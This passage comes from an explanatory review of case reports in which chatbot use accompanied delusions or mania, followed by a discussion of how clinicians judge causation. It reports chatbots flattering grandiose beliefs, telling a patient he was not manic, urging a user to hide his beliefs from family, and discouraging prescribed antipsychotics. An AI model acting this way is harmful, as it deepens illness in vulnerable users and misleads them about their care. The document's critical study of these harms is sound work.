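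Three months after the first episode, she lost sleep again because of air travel. She once more believed that she was in contact with her brother, and she also believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. Cariprazine worked again, and after three days she left hospital with no persistent delusions. She told her doctors that she had always been prone to magical thinking, and she planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

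Pierre and colleagues conclude from the logs that the chatbot clearly helped the first delusions to form. They say the second set arose largely without its encouragement, which they treat as some evidence for coincidence. They also list her mood disorder, the stimulant, lost sleep and magical thinking as possible contributors. Venlafaxine could be added to their list, because she was taking it before both episodes and antidepressants can trigger mania in people prone to bipolar disorder. It remains unclear whether she had a brief psychotic disorder or mania with psychosis.

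Live Science's *A woman experienced delusions of communicating with her dead brother* notes that the case is unusual because the doctors could see in the chat logs how the belief formed as it happened, and did not have to rely on the patient's memory. This holds for the first episode, but Pierre and colleagues quote none of GPT-5's replies from the weeks before the second.

### Mania after psychedelic drugs

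Shah and Morrin describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, no known mental illness in his family and no regular medication. He had gambling debts and stress at work, and a parent had died a few years earlier. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms (a very large dose), 5 ml of a liquid preparation, about a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total.

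His partner and a friend brought him to a London emergency department after he had been behaving strangely for about a week. He was euphoric, talked too fast and approached strangers. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study it because of its link to AI. He was no longer intoxicated or in withdrawal, and he had no hallucinations. Routine blood tests were normal. He had been talking intensively to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for what he called "post-psychedelic integration", which means making sense of a past drug experience.

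He later gave his doctors a transcript that begins after the drug use and ends in the emergency department, as he waited to be detained. At first he asked how magic mushrooms might "unleash" his potential. ChatGPT emphasised the benefits, briefly mentioned the risks, and gave guidance on how often to take the mushrooms. His claims then became more grandiose. He said that he was going to leave his job for a career in music, that he had "cracked the code", and that his recorded thoughts would make him famous. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT told him that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". He also asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire, and it replied that he had a "billion-pound brain" and suggested ways to brand and promote his message.

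Several of his questions show that he still had doubts. He asked whether his experiences were real, what mania was, why he was in hospital, and whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Each time, ChatGPT could have told him that he might be ill. When he asked about mania, it replied that people who have it usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. The general statement is fair, but the conclusion about him was wrong. He had come to hospital because other people were worried about him, and the doctors found that he recognised little as wrong apart from his insomnia. When he asked why he was in hospital, ChatGPT replied that his experience was too vast for most people and that "systems react instead of understand". It also told him that its answers were correct for his situation and based on real psychological science.

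ChatGPT sometimes urged caution, advising him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. It agreed that he had created a parallel universe, but only in the sense that his perception had shifted. Shah and Morrin still judge the replies highly supportive of his beliefs overall. They found no request for such replies in the transcript, which they call complete, but they acknowledge that he may have made one in a separate chat they did not see.

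In the emergency department, the man refused the antipsychotic olanzapine and said that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. The transcript shows that ChatGPT had discouraged the drug and recommended supplements. His doctors recorded the refusal at the time, which makes it the best-documented effect of the chatbot in the case, though he might have refused anyway. Weeks later, when his care plan restricted chatbot use, he stopped taking olanzapine against medical advice.

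The hospital detained him under the Mental Health Act, which allows up to 28 days for assessment and initial treatment. He then agreed to take 5 mg of olanzapine a day. Staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan and explained to him why health information from AI can be unreliable. Restricting what a patient may read limits a legal right. Shah and Morrin justify the restriction on the grounds that he lacked the capacity to make the decision himself and that it was regularly reviewed. Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. At home he called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

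He then spent six weeks as a voluntary patient in a private hospital. He arrived with hypomania, a milder form of mania, and stopped taking olanzapine during his stay. The doctors accepted this because he now had the capacity to refuse it, and he continued to recover. The final diagnosis was a manic episode brought on by drugs, and Shah and Morrin consider drugs the likelier cause.

In an account written after his recovery, the patient compares psychosis to "trying to explain a dream, whilst still in the dream". He had used AI reliably for years at home and at work and had come to trust it. He writes that the conversation never had to end because the computer could always reply, and he began ignoring his family, friends and doctors. He later put "the same prompt" into a different model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. He takes this as evidence for better safeguards, but the evidence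 is weak because the other model received one prompt without the long preceding conversation.

### A first manic episode in a Danish student

In August 2026, Danish psychiatrists described a man in his twenties with no history of mental illness, no serious mental illness in his family and no drug use. He was finishing a master's thesis and had friends, a girlfriend and a close family. He was also under strain because a close relative was dying, both of his parents had recently been diagnosed with serious illnesses, and a foot injury kept him from exercising regularly.

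He had used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks until, about three months before his admission, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he said later. He began writing to it much more. Over about four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement with roots in a force as old as the universe. He and ChatGPT called the movement "the Herd". When the United States imposed tariffs in April 2025, he became convinced that he could protect Europe from their effects by predicting the stock market. According to the psychiatrists, ChatGPT consistently encouraged these beliefs, connected them to events in the news, and urged him to hide them from people who did not understand him.

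His family first noticed a change on a trip eight weeks before his admission, when he was elated, unusually talkative and worried about the state of the world. He saw a psychologist occasionally and seemed to improve slightly before getting worse. Sensing that something major was about to happen on the markets, he spent two days walking the grounds of the Danish parliament until the security service asked him to leave. The night before his family took him to hospital, he shouted from his balcony. The next day he contacted several prominent politicians to offer his help. He thought they were calling on him through the media, and he compared himself to Winston Churchill.

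He agreed to enter a closed ward, but he went into other patients' rooms at night and threw water at a doctor. Staff detained him and injected him with the sedative lorazepam against his will. He calmed down over the next few days, and on the fifth day he left at his own request, although staff urged him to stay. They prescribed olanzapine, which he never took. He later said that he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out. Three weeks later he had no delusions and understood that he had been psychotic. At three months he was back to his usual self but fragile and full of self-doubt, and at seven months he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

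Unlike most of the other patients, he recovered without taking an antipsychotic. He kept using ChatGPT in hospital, and its replies kept confirming his beliefs.

He had mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at the emergency department, but nobody asked him more about it. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article about people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. The newspaper had looked for Danish cases and found none, according to the article. He contacted the journalist, and his psychiatrist then read the full chat log. Until then, the doctors had been undecided between a manic episode and a different acute psychotic disorder. They saw from the log how grandiose he had been and settled on a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

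The man said that "if I hadn't had access to ChatGPT, it would never have happened," and his doctors fully agree. His case has the fewest obvious competing explanations of any published, but the evidence has gaps. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, whereas his family thought he was sleeping less than usual at the start. The published list of tests contains no drug screen, so the conclusion that he had taken no drugs relies on his history. One of the psychiatrists had been warning of such delusions since 2023 and was therefore not a neutral judge of the case. Seven months is also a short time to rule out bipolar disorder, which often first appears in a person's twenties.

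### Chatbots as companions

The other reports are shorter and include less detail about what the chatbot wrote. In two of them, a lonely person used a chatbot for company, and the delusions developed from a wish to be loved.

Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl who asked a chatbot about someone she liked and was falsely told that the person liked her back. When she asked about past lives and her ancestors' practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had a history of bullying, anxiety and depression with suicidal thoughts, and mood disorders ran in her family. "I would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it," she said later, calling it "a replacement friend".

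When her parents brought her to hospital, she had not slept for a week. She believed she had special importance and that others could hear her thoughts, and she heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. She also had a cold, a slight fever, a fast heartbeat and spells of confusion, and she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Fever with confusion can be a sign of a brain infection, so doctors admitted her to a children's ward and investigated extensively. They found no physical disease, although Aquilina thinks she probably had a viral illness. She took olanzapine and, for a short time, sedatives, and her mania cleared within three weeks of intensive treatment at home. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

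That diagnosis makes it more likely that she would have become manic at some point anyway. The conversations may still have harmed her, but their effect is harder to separate from that of an illness that was already developing. Aquilina does not name the chatbot.

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) presents a case from Budapest to illustrate its theory that chatbot use can resemble an addiction. The patient was a 30-year-old software developer who had no psychiatric history and used no drugs, though her mother had been treated for depression. She had a two-year-old who was often ill, a demanding job to return to, and a husband she found distant. About a year before she became ill, she began discussing her marriage with a chatbot. Over several months, these conversations grew to several hours a day, often late at night, and she spoke to her husband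 less and less.

The replies came to resemble what she wished he would say. She concluded that he was secretly writing them to her through the program. Later she felt that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them, and began to fear surveillance. Doctors ruled out intoxication and neurological disease. They treated her with an antipsychotic, restored her sleep, reduced her chatbot use and provided psychotherapy. Her psychosis faded over several weeks, but her worries about the marriage remained.

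Treuer and Incze do not say that the chatbot ever agreed that her husband was its author. By their account, kind and attentive replies were enough for her to build the delusion on. A company would have difficulty detecting this, because each reply could be acceptable on its own. But the report quotes no messages and includes no chat log, so readers cannot check the tone of the replies.

### Advice against medication

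Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a 19-year-old who was psychotic before he began spending his evenings using a chatbot. He believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. His only earlier problem had been social anxiety, for which he had seen a school counsellor. A specialist clinic diagnosed first-episode psychosis and prescribed daily tablets of paliperidone, an antipsychotic, but he had hardly improved after six weeks.

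A peer-support worker who had won his trust found out at least part of the reason. The patient was spending several hours a day talking to a chatbot that he called Noah and described as "the only person that understands me". When he raised worries about his medicine, the chatbot repeatedly supported his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The drug may have seemed ineffective largely because he was not taking it. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas add that he might have missed doses anyway, because he did not think he was ill.

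With his and his parents' agreement, the clinic switched him to long-acting injections of the same drug, so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take it. The staff discussed his relationship with the chatbot and the specific harm its medication advice had done, without arguing about whether Noah was right. In four weekly sessions, they explained how chatbots work and why they tend to agree with their users. He and the staff planned for him to delete the chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use the chatbot only for brief supervised tasks, and join a support group for people with social anxiety. Over about three months, he held his delusions less firmly and began to complain that the chatbot had misled him. How stable he was closely tracked whether he accepted the injections, which suggests that the missed medication mattered most.

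Chong, a psychiatrist at Singapore's Institute of Mental Health, had a similar patient, a man with schizophrenia who felt well and asked ChatGPT whether he could stop his medication. It praised his "journey of courageously pursuing (his) own course". He relapsed soon afterwards and went into hospital. Chong was most disturbed that the man felt better understood by the chatbot than by his psychiatrist or his family. People with schizophrenia often stop their medication when they feel well, even without encouragement, and the newspaper column doesn't give the dates and doses that might show how much the reply mattered. Still, this was a medical question, and the safe answer was clearly to talk to the doctor who prescribed the medication.

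### Cases with thinner evidence

*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old American who called the police from a hotel because he felt "spooked". He did freelance work with AI and believed that unseen forces were targeting him for it. He used AI tools to ask questions, compile data and generate symbols, one of which he connected with a symbol from his childhood. He wrote about "quantum research" and weaponised memes. His father said the man had been working longer and longer hours with AI and sleeping very little.

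He also used cannabis, and his hormone levels suggested he used anabolic steroids. Both had made him psychotic before. He declined admission, and the hospital could not hold him because he posed no imminent threat. He went home the next day, and the report ends there. Caldwell and Ho think AI probably worsened his condition by keeping him working and awake. But they name no product and quote no AI output, so a reader can't tell whether a chatbot encouraged his beliefs or he just worked too much and had delusions about his job.

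Outside Europe and North America, the clearest account of new delusions concerns Chong's other patient, an analytics consultant in his thirties who worked entirely from home. Chong says the man had been physically and mentally healthy. After several sleepless nights of talking to ChatGPT, he decided that he and the whole world were illusions created by a superintelligent AI and that he was a "god incarnate". He became aggressive, and police eventually took him to hospital. He told Chong, with a hint of pride, that he might be Singapore's first case of ChatGPT-induced psychosis. The patient had already adopted the press's explanation, and Chong accepts it too. However, Chong does not mention a drug test or quote the conversation in the column.

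*Suicide Attempt in an Adolescent with Psychotic Depression and ADHD* (Şahin, Çobanoğlu Osmanlı and Kılınç, 2026), a report from Turkey, describes a 17-year-old who took an overdose after talking to a chatbot. He had a psychiatric history and was already delusional and impulsive. Şahin and colleagues treat the chatbot as one contributing factor and criticise earlier reports for presenting AI as the sole trigger. That criticism does not fit the journal reports on delusions described here, nearly all of which list several other factors.

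The Asia Business Daily article *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading* describes a neurologist in Japan, under the pseudonym Taka, whom ChatGPT called a "revolutionary thinker" while discussing his work. He came to believe that he could read minds and that his backpack held a bomb. He says that ChatGPT told him to leave the bag in a toilet at Tokyo Station and that he then told the police on its advice. The police searched the bag and found nothing. He later felt that the chatbot was controlling his mind and stopped using it, but his delusions got worse. No treating doctor has published his history, so nothing rules out an ordinary psychosis that began while he happened to be using ChatGPT.

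Readers can also easily count the same patient twice. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises a series by Altinisik and colleagues about three autistic males. A 30-year-old became manic and needed three hospital stays, a 17-year-old became severely depressed and harmed himself, and a 14-year-old died by suicide after growing attached to a chatbot. The 30-year-old closely resembles Jacob Irwin, an autistic American of the same age. According to Black Enterprise's *ChatGPT Admits To Driving Man On The Spectrum Into Manic Episode*, Irwin went into hospital twice in one month after ChatGPT praised his theory of faster-than-light travel. The 14-year-old resembles Sewell Setzer, a Florida boy whose mother has sued over his death. If the series drew on news stories and lawsuits, it may contain no new patients.

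### What recurs across the cases

The table covers the seven patients with delusions or mania from medical reports and Chong's two patients from Singapore. "Not reported" means only that the published account omits the detail, which is common in the shorter accounts.

| Patient | Log available | Earlier mental illness | Drugs or stimulants | Sleep loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26 (Pierre and colleagues) | Yes | Depression, anxiety, ADHD | Prescribed methylphenidate | Severe | Recovered, relapsed at three months, recovered again |
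| Man, 30s (Shah and Morrin) | Yes | None | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol | Severe | Recovered over about two months |
| Danish student, 20s | Yes, read about six months after discharge | None | None known | Little or none by smartwatch | Recovered, well at seven months |
| Girl, 13 (Aquilina) | Yes, found by her parents | Anxiety and depressive symptoms | Energy drinks | Total for a week | Mania cleared, then depression and a bipolar diagnosis |
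| Man, 41 (Caldwell and Ho) | None reported | Drug-induced psychosis, anxiety | Cannabis, probable anabolic steroids | Marked | Declined admission, later course unknown |
| Man, 19 (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas) | None reported | Social anxiety, then psychosis before heavy chatbot use | Not reported | Not reported | Improved on injections |
| Woman, 30 (Treuer and Incze) | None reported | None | None | Chronic | Recovered over several weeks |
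| Man, 30s (Chong) | None reported | None | Not reported | Several nights | Hospital stay, later course not reported |
| Man with schizophrenia (Chong) | One phrase quoted | Schizophrenia | Not reported | Not reported | Relapse and hospital stay |

Lost sleep is the most common feature, reported in six of the nine patients. Several of them used the chatbot at night. Because mania also keeps people awake, lost sleep can be a trigger, a symptom or both.

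Mania is more prominent than the name "AI psychosis" suggests. The London man, the Danish student and the 13-year-old girl all had manic episodes, and Pierre and colleagues consider mania a possible diagnosis for the 26-year-old. Hallucinations are much less common. Only the girl clearly heard voices, although Caldwell and Ho could not tell whether their patient had heard something too.

Technical knowledge did not prevent the delusions. Four of the nine people worked with software, data or AI, or had worked with language models before. Pierre and colleagues recommend teaching people more about AI as one form of prevention, but their own patient understood well how language models work. The man in London had used AI for years without trouble, which he thinks made him trust it.

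ChatGPT is the only chatbot identified in the accounts of these nine patients, and the only versions identified are GPT-4o and GPT-5. Several companies have since released much newer models, but no detailed case report yet describes a patient who used one.

In most of the cases, relatives saw that something was wrong before the patient did. The Danish psychiatrists found no sign in their patient's chat log that ChatGPT had ever raised concern about his state. The London man's partner, who had watched him spend a week talking to the chatbot, told his doctors, "we do not want him on ChatGPT".

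## What a single case can show about cause

The London man's partner wanted him to stop using ChatGPT, while his doctors thought drugs were the more likely cause of his mania. Both may have been right, because a chatbot can worsen an illness it did not start. Drug-safety specialists have long had to distinguish between such possibilities in individual patients, and their methods are the obvious ones to try in chatbot cases.

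### How specialists judge a suspected side effect

Suppose a woman develops a rash three days after starting an antibiotic. A specialist first checks that the rash came after the first dose, at an interval that makes sense for an allergy. Dechallenge means stopping the drug to see whether the rash fades, and rechallenge means giving it again to see whether the rash returns. The specialist also asks whether a larger dose made the rash worse, whether a virus or another medicine could explain it, and whether any test can confirm the allergy.

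According to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a positive rechallenge is among the strongest evidence in drug safety. A positive dechallenge is weaker, because some illnesses come and go by themselves. If doctors also treat the reaction, nobody can judge the dechallenge accurately, since the treatment may explain the recovery. This is a serious problem for the chatbot cases, because most of the patients with delusions received an antipsychotic.

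Experts who judge cause informally often disagree. In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981) asked two physicians and four pharmacists to sort 63 published cases into definite, probable, possible and doubtful reactions. Any two of them agreed on only about half the cases. Agreement rose to between 83% and 92% when they used a scored ten-question questionnaire, now known as the Naranjo scale. A total of 9 or more means a definite reaction, 5 to 8 a probable one, 1 to 4 a possible one, and 0 or less a doubtful one.

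Naranjo and colleagues acknowledged that their raters, even when they agreed, "could also all be wrong". The raters disagreed most on the question about alternative causes, which is usually the hardest question in a chatbot case too. Others have had less success with the scale. LiverTox, an American government reference work on liver damage from drugs, cites a Spanish study in which two reviewers scored 225 suspected liver injuries and agreed on only 45% of them.

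The WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, uses verbal categories instead of points. A link is "possible" if the timing is reasonable but a disease or another drug could also explain the event. It is "probable" if other explanations are unlikely and the patient's course after stopping the drug makes clinical sense. It is "certain" if, in addition, the event is a specific, recognised medical disorder, nothing else can explain it, and a rechallenge supports the link or the evidence is already convincing without one. A link is "unlikely" if the timing is improbable and something else plausibly explains the event. Two further categories cover reports that await more data and reports that nobody can judge.

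According to the WHO-UMC guidance, no such assessment can prove a connection or measure how much a drug contributed. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* states that physicians tend to overestimate the likelihood that a drug is to blame, and that different scoring methods generally agree very poorly.

### Anecdotes that need no further proof

A few single cases are nevertheless conclusive. Aronson and Hauben (2006) describe four kinds in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*. In the first, the drug is physically present in the damage, as when a kidney stone consists almost entirely of the diuretic triamterene. In the second, the place or pattern of the injury identifies the cause, as with an ulcer where someone held an aspirin tablet against the gum. In the third, a test can reproduce the damage, as when doctors put a drug on a patch of skin, shine light on it and see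 whether the patient's light-sensitive rash appears there. The fourth is an infection by the same organism that the medicine contained. They add that even a conclusive case does not show how often the harm occurs, which only formal studies can measure.

Psychosis after a conversation with a chatbot fits none of the four. A chatbot leaves no trace in the body, and the delusions of people who use chatbots look much like those of other patients. The nearest equivalent to a trace is a phrase that the patient has picked up from the chatbot. The London man told his doctors that he was using technology as a mirror, and Shah and Morrin found the same idea stated emphatically in ChatGPT's replies in his transcript. Unless he raised it first, this shows where one of his ideas came from.

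But Aronson and Hauben make an exception for kidney stones that contain only a little triamterene, because the drug may have been caught up in a stone that was forming anyway. A chatbot's phrase could likewise have become part of a delusion in someone who was already ill.

### Which criteria work for a conversation

The table lists simplified versions of the Naranjo questions, the points for each answer, and how a clinician could use each question in a chatbot case. An answer of "do not know" scores 0.

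| Question | Yes | No | Use for a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of the reaction? | +1 | 0 | Detailed reports exist, but none is conclusive |
| Did it begin after the drug was given? | +2 | −1 | Works if someone can date the first symptoms |
| Did it improve after stopping the drug or giving an antidote? | +1 | 0 | Works only if little else changed |
| Did it return when the drug was resumed? | +2 | −1 | Unethical to test on purpose, and the chatbot may have changed |
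| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | Works, but needs a very thorough history |
| Did it return on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No practical equivalent |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent |
| Did severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 | Hours and messages are countable, but illness can increase them |
| Had the patient reacted similarly before? | +1 | 0 | Works, but most patients had no earlier episode |
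| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Works, since a clinician's direct observation counts |

In the strongest case a clinic is likely to see, a patient becomes psychotic after starting to use a chatbot, doctors rule out every other cause, and the illness clears up without medication when the conversations stop. That case scores 2 for timing, 1 for recovery, 2 for the absence of other causes and 1 for the clinical examination, for a total of 6, or "probable". Under the WHO-UMC rules, the link can probably never be rated "certain", because psychosis is not specific to chatbots. An event without that specificity cannot qualify even after a positive rechallenge.

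The order of events can also be hard to establish. A patient can usually say when she took the first tablet of a drug, but most chatbot cases begin with harmless everyday use and drift gradually towards strange beliefs, according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026). The exposure and the illness may both lack a clear first day. A clinician could date the exposure from when the patient opened an account, when the conversations became personal, or when they began to last all night, and the choice could change whether the exposure or the illness appears to have come first.

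Chat logs partly make up for these weaknesses because they record exposure far better than most drug reports do. Doctors often have to trust a patient's account of which pills he took and when, but a complete chat log contains every message in order. It can show whether the patient or the chatbot introduced an idea, and whether the chatbot encouraged it or objected.

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, suggest that long conversations with an agreeable chatbot could slowly change a person's sense of what is real and shared with others, before any particular false belief appears. They call this "existential drift". If they are right, someone searching a chat log for the message that caused the harm might never find one. This is still a philosophical proposal, and Nielsen and Osler do not claim that the drift always leads to delusions.

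### Two links in the bromide case

The case of the man who ate sodium bromide involves two causal claims. One is that bromide made him psychotic, and the other is that ChatGPT led him to eat it.

The evidence for the first claim is very good, though the Naranjo score hardly reflects this. Bromide is a well-known cause of psychosis (1 point), his symptoms followed three months of eating it (2), the level in his blood was toxic (1), and clinicians observed the psychosis (1), for a total of 5. A strict rater would subtract a point because his lack of vitamin B12 could also cause psychosis, and would give nothing for his recovery because he took an antipsychotic as well as stopping the bromide. The score would then be 4, which counts as only "possible".

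A more generous rater could treat the vitamin deficiency as an unsettled question (0) and count the saline that flushed out the bromide as an antidote (1). LiverTox's instructions also allow the 2 points for rechallenge when the link is well known and repeating the exposure would be unethical. These choices would bring the total to 8, the top of the "probable" range.

Even a score of 8 seems too low, and clinical judgement is a better guide here than the scale. A bromide level about 230 times the normal maximum scores the same single point as a level barely in the toxic range. The scale gives no points for the false chloride reading that led the doctors to suspect bromide before the patient told them about it, or for his staying well after coming off the antipsychotic. Naranjo and colleagues, however, were studying reactions to medicines at ordinary doses and explicitly excluded poisonings.

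The claim about ChatGPT rests on the man's memory and on the doctors' experiment with ChatGPT 3.5. The experiment made his account believable but could not show what he would have done without ChatGPT. He gave that account after he had begun to recover, so it is more trustworthy than anything he might have said while psychotic. But he had already decided to give up chloride, and a web search might have given him the same idea.

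Dechallenge cannot help with this link. Once he had the idea and the bromide, closing ChatGPT would have changed nothing.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* argues that a medical expert would very probably not have mentioned sodium bromide to someone looking for a substitute for table salt. That is a fair criticism of ChatGPT as a source of advice, but it is the wrong comparison for judging cause, because the man had been reading on his own and there is no sign that he would otherwise have asked an expert.

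The claim that ChatGPT led to the man's psychosis is less certain than either of the two claims it depends on, that bromide caused the psychosis and that he would not have eaten bromide without ChatGPT. If, for illustration, a reader is 95% sure of the first and, given that, 70% sure of the second, the chance that both are true is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%. The blood test can raise confidence only in the first claim.

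### Why the relapse was a poor rechallenge

The 26-year-old woman who looked for her dead brother became psychotic while using ChatGPT, recovered in hospital, went back to ChatGPT and became psychotic again. This resembles a drug rechallenge, which the other cases lack. It would be strong evidence if the chatbot were a drug and nothing else had changed.

The patient's doctors changed her medicines and gave her antipsychotics during her first hospital stay, so her recovery can't be attributed to stopping ChatGPT. By the time she relapsed, she was off the antipsychotic that had worked, back on her stimulant and antidepressant, and short of sleep. Any of these changes might have caused the relapse without a chatbot.

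The exposure was different too. In LiverTox, a rechallenge counts as positive only if the patient takes the same drug again at a similar dose and by the same route. The woman had moved to GPT-5, and Pierre and colleagues report that her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. If the suspected cause is a chatbot's endorsement of strange ideas, she may have had much less exposure to it the second time.

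Sleep loss fits the timing best. After leaving hospital, she resumed her medicines and her long conversations with ChatGPT but did not relapse until three months later, after a period of short sleep. Her first episode had also followed severe sleep loss. ChatGPT may still have contributed to that episode, since she spent one of the sleepless nights before it talking to the chatbot. The first episode may also have made her more vulnerable to a second. But the relapse adds little to the evidence that ChatGPT contributed to her illness, and may slightly weaken it.

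On the Naranjo scale, ChatGPT's part in the first episode scores 2 for timing and 1 for the clinical examination, minus 1 for alternative causes, for a total of 2, or "possible". Her stimulant, methylphenidate, gets the same points plus 1 more because psychosis is a known side effect of stimulants, for a total of 3. Under the scale's instructions, the suspect with the highest score should count as the cause, which here would be methylphenidate. The extra point seems a poor reason to choose the drug. She was already taking it when she first opened ChatGPT, and the point reflects only how much doctors have written about the drug.

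Any new hazard has the same handicap, because no conclusive reports exist when it harms its first patients. The WHO-UMC system gives less weight to earlier knowledge because it is partly meant to find unknown reactions. This woman's case also belongs in that system's "possible" category.

### When the illness drives the chatbot use

Even if we knew exactly when a patient used the chatbot, heavy use might be an early symptom of the illness rather than its cause, as Sarma suggests. Researchers call this reverse causation. A young man who is becoming psychotic may avoid his friends, sleep badly and see hidden meanings everywhere, and he can discuss those meanings with a chatbot at any hour. Someone becoming manic has more ideas than other people can bear to hear, but can keep telling them to a chatbot.

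Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe the clearest example. Their 19-year-old patient already believed he was receiving coded messages when he came to their clinic. His time online then grew from a few hours of games and social media to whole evenings with a chatbot. Someone who first met him then could easily have concluded that the chatbot had made him psychotic. The London man's transcript also begins after he had taken the drugs, so it does not support the idea that ChatGPT started his illness.

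Reverse causation does not rule out harm. The 19-year-old's illness probably drew him to the chatbot, which then encouraged him to skip his medication, and that probably prolonged the illness. Because influence can run in both directions, the dose question on the Naranjo scale works badly here. If a patient gets worse as he spends more hours chatting, the extra hours may be causing the decline, resulting from it, or both.

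The same ambiguity may appear in hospital records. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) found that patients whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis were more often in a first episode than psychotic patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. People may be especially easy to influence when an illness is just beginning, or the onset of illness may make them turn to chatbots.

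To separate these explanations, someone has to date the first symptoms without relying on the patient's memory. The Danish student's family noticed a change eight weeks before his admission, and his heavy use of ChatGPT had begun about three months before admission, so the use seems to have come first by about a month. This is better evidence than most of the other reports contain, but it is not decisive. The diary upload that started his heavy use may have been an ordinary response to a very hard year or an early sign of mania that nobody recognised.

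### Causing, triggering, worsening and supplying content

"Did the chatbot cause it?" can mean several things. In the fullest sense, a chatbot causes an illness if the person would otherwise have stayed well. It triggers an episode if the person was already prone to one and might have had it later for some other reason. It worsens an existing illness if it makes the symptoms more severe or longer-lasting, or makes treatment harder. Or it may supply only the content of a delusion, so that a person who would have become just as ill anyway believes a chatbot is persecuting him, when he might otherwise have suspected his neighbours.

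Content is the easiest of these to observe, but it is the weakest evidence about cause. Nielsen and Osler draw on the psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers's distinction between the content of an experience, such as a white mouse, and its form, such as remembering, imagining or hallucinating the mouse. A belief that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatments. Grandiose, persecutory and romantic delusions existed long before chatbots. Nielsen and Osler therefore describe much of "AI psychosis" as "old wine in new bottles", a phrase they take from earlier psychiatric work.

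The content of a delusion can mislead about its cause. A rule that counted only delusions about AI would include the patient in *Machine Madness*, whose delusions were entirely about AI, even though he was using cannabis and probably anabolic steroids, both of which had made him psychotic before. The same rule would miss the Danish student, whose doctors blame ChatGPT for the whole episode, because his delusions concerned a secret resistance movement and the stock market.

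The typology by Torous, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux instead classifies cases by the chatbot's role: catalyst of a new illness, amplifier of an existing one, co-author of a plan, or object of a delusion. In the Harvard Gazette, Torous illustrates the amplifier with a hypothetical patient who manages a diagnosed illness well until a pretend romance with a chatbot keeps her up all night and away from other people. His example there of a co-author is the chatbot used by Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Nielsen and Osler recount that his chatbot "girlfriend" called his plan "very wise".

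Torous illustrates the object role with someone who is already developing schizophrenia when delusions about a chatbot appear. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia.

The typology improves on a single label because the roles call for different responses. Removing the chatbot could help a patient if it acts as an amplifier, but may do little if it is only the subject of the patient's delusions. Clinicians can also apply the roles fairly consistently. In a test by Bergson and colleagues, two raters who sorted patients by role from their hospital notes agreed about 83% of the time.

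The roles overlap, however. ChatGPT acted as an amplifier when it reinforced the London man's grandiose beliefs and as a co-author when it helped him plan how to promote them. The bromide case fits none of the four roles, because the chatbot supplied chemical information and the bromide itself caused the harm.

Torous first defines the catalyst role by the absence of any earlier psychotic illness, which a doctor can check in the records. Later in the interview, he describes a person who "was not likely to develop the illness" without the chatbot, which a doctor cannot establish from any record. Most people who develop schizophrenia have no earlier history of psychosis, so a clinician using the first definition will count some people as catalyst cases who would have become ill anyway. Torous accepts that the role is very hard to prove.

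### The case for a causal role and the case against

The case for a causal role rests partly on what chatbots wrote before patients became openly psychotic. Pierre and colleagues, who found such messages in the 26-year-old woman's logs, contrast her with patients who believe that the television is sending them messages. Torous, who makes the same comparison, says he can convincingly tell such a patient that the television isn't talking to her, but a chatbot does reply and may agree with her.

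Some of the patients, especially the Danish student, also had few of the usual risk factors. Among the 185 accounts of harm in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), only 32.4% mentioned an earlier mental illness and 5.9% an earlier psychosis. These figures are weak evidence because the accounts are survey responses, and people may not know about an earlier illness or may leave it out.

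The first argument against inferring cause from a single case is that people have long had delusions about new technology. They had delusions about radio and television when those were new, and Pierre and colleagues cite evidence that technological themes are now common in patients' delusions. If a first psychotic episode coincides with heavy chatbot use by chance, the delusions will often involve the chatbot because the person was using it all day.

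Risk factors are also easy to miss. Pierre and colleagues list undiagnosed mood disorders, lost sleep, recent trauma, caffeine, cannabis, a family history of psychosis and a long-standing belief in the supernatural. A journalist or a doctor in a busy emergency department could overlook every one of these. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review that found it still unclear whether chatbots can produce psychosis in people without an existing vulnerability.

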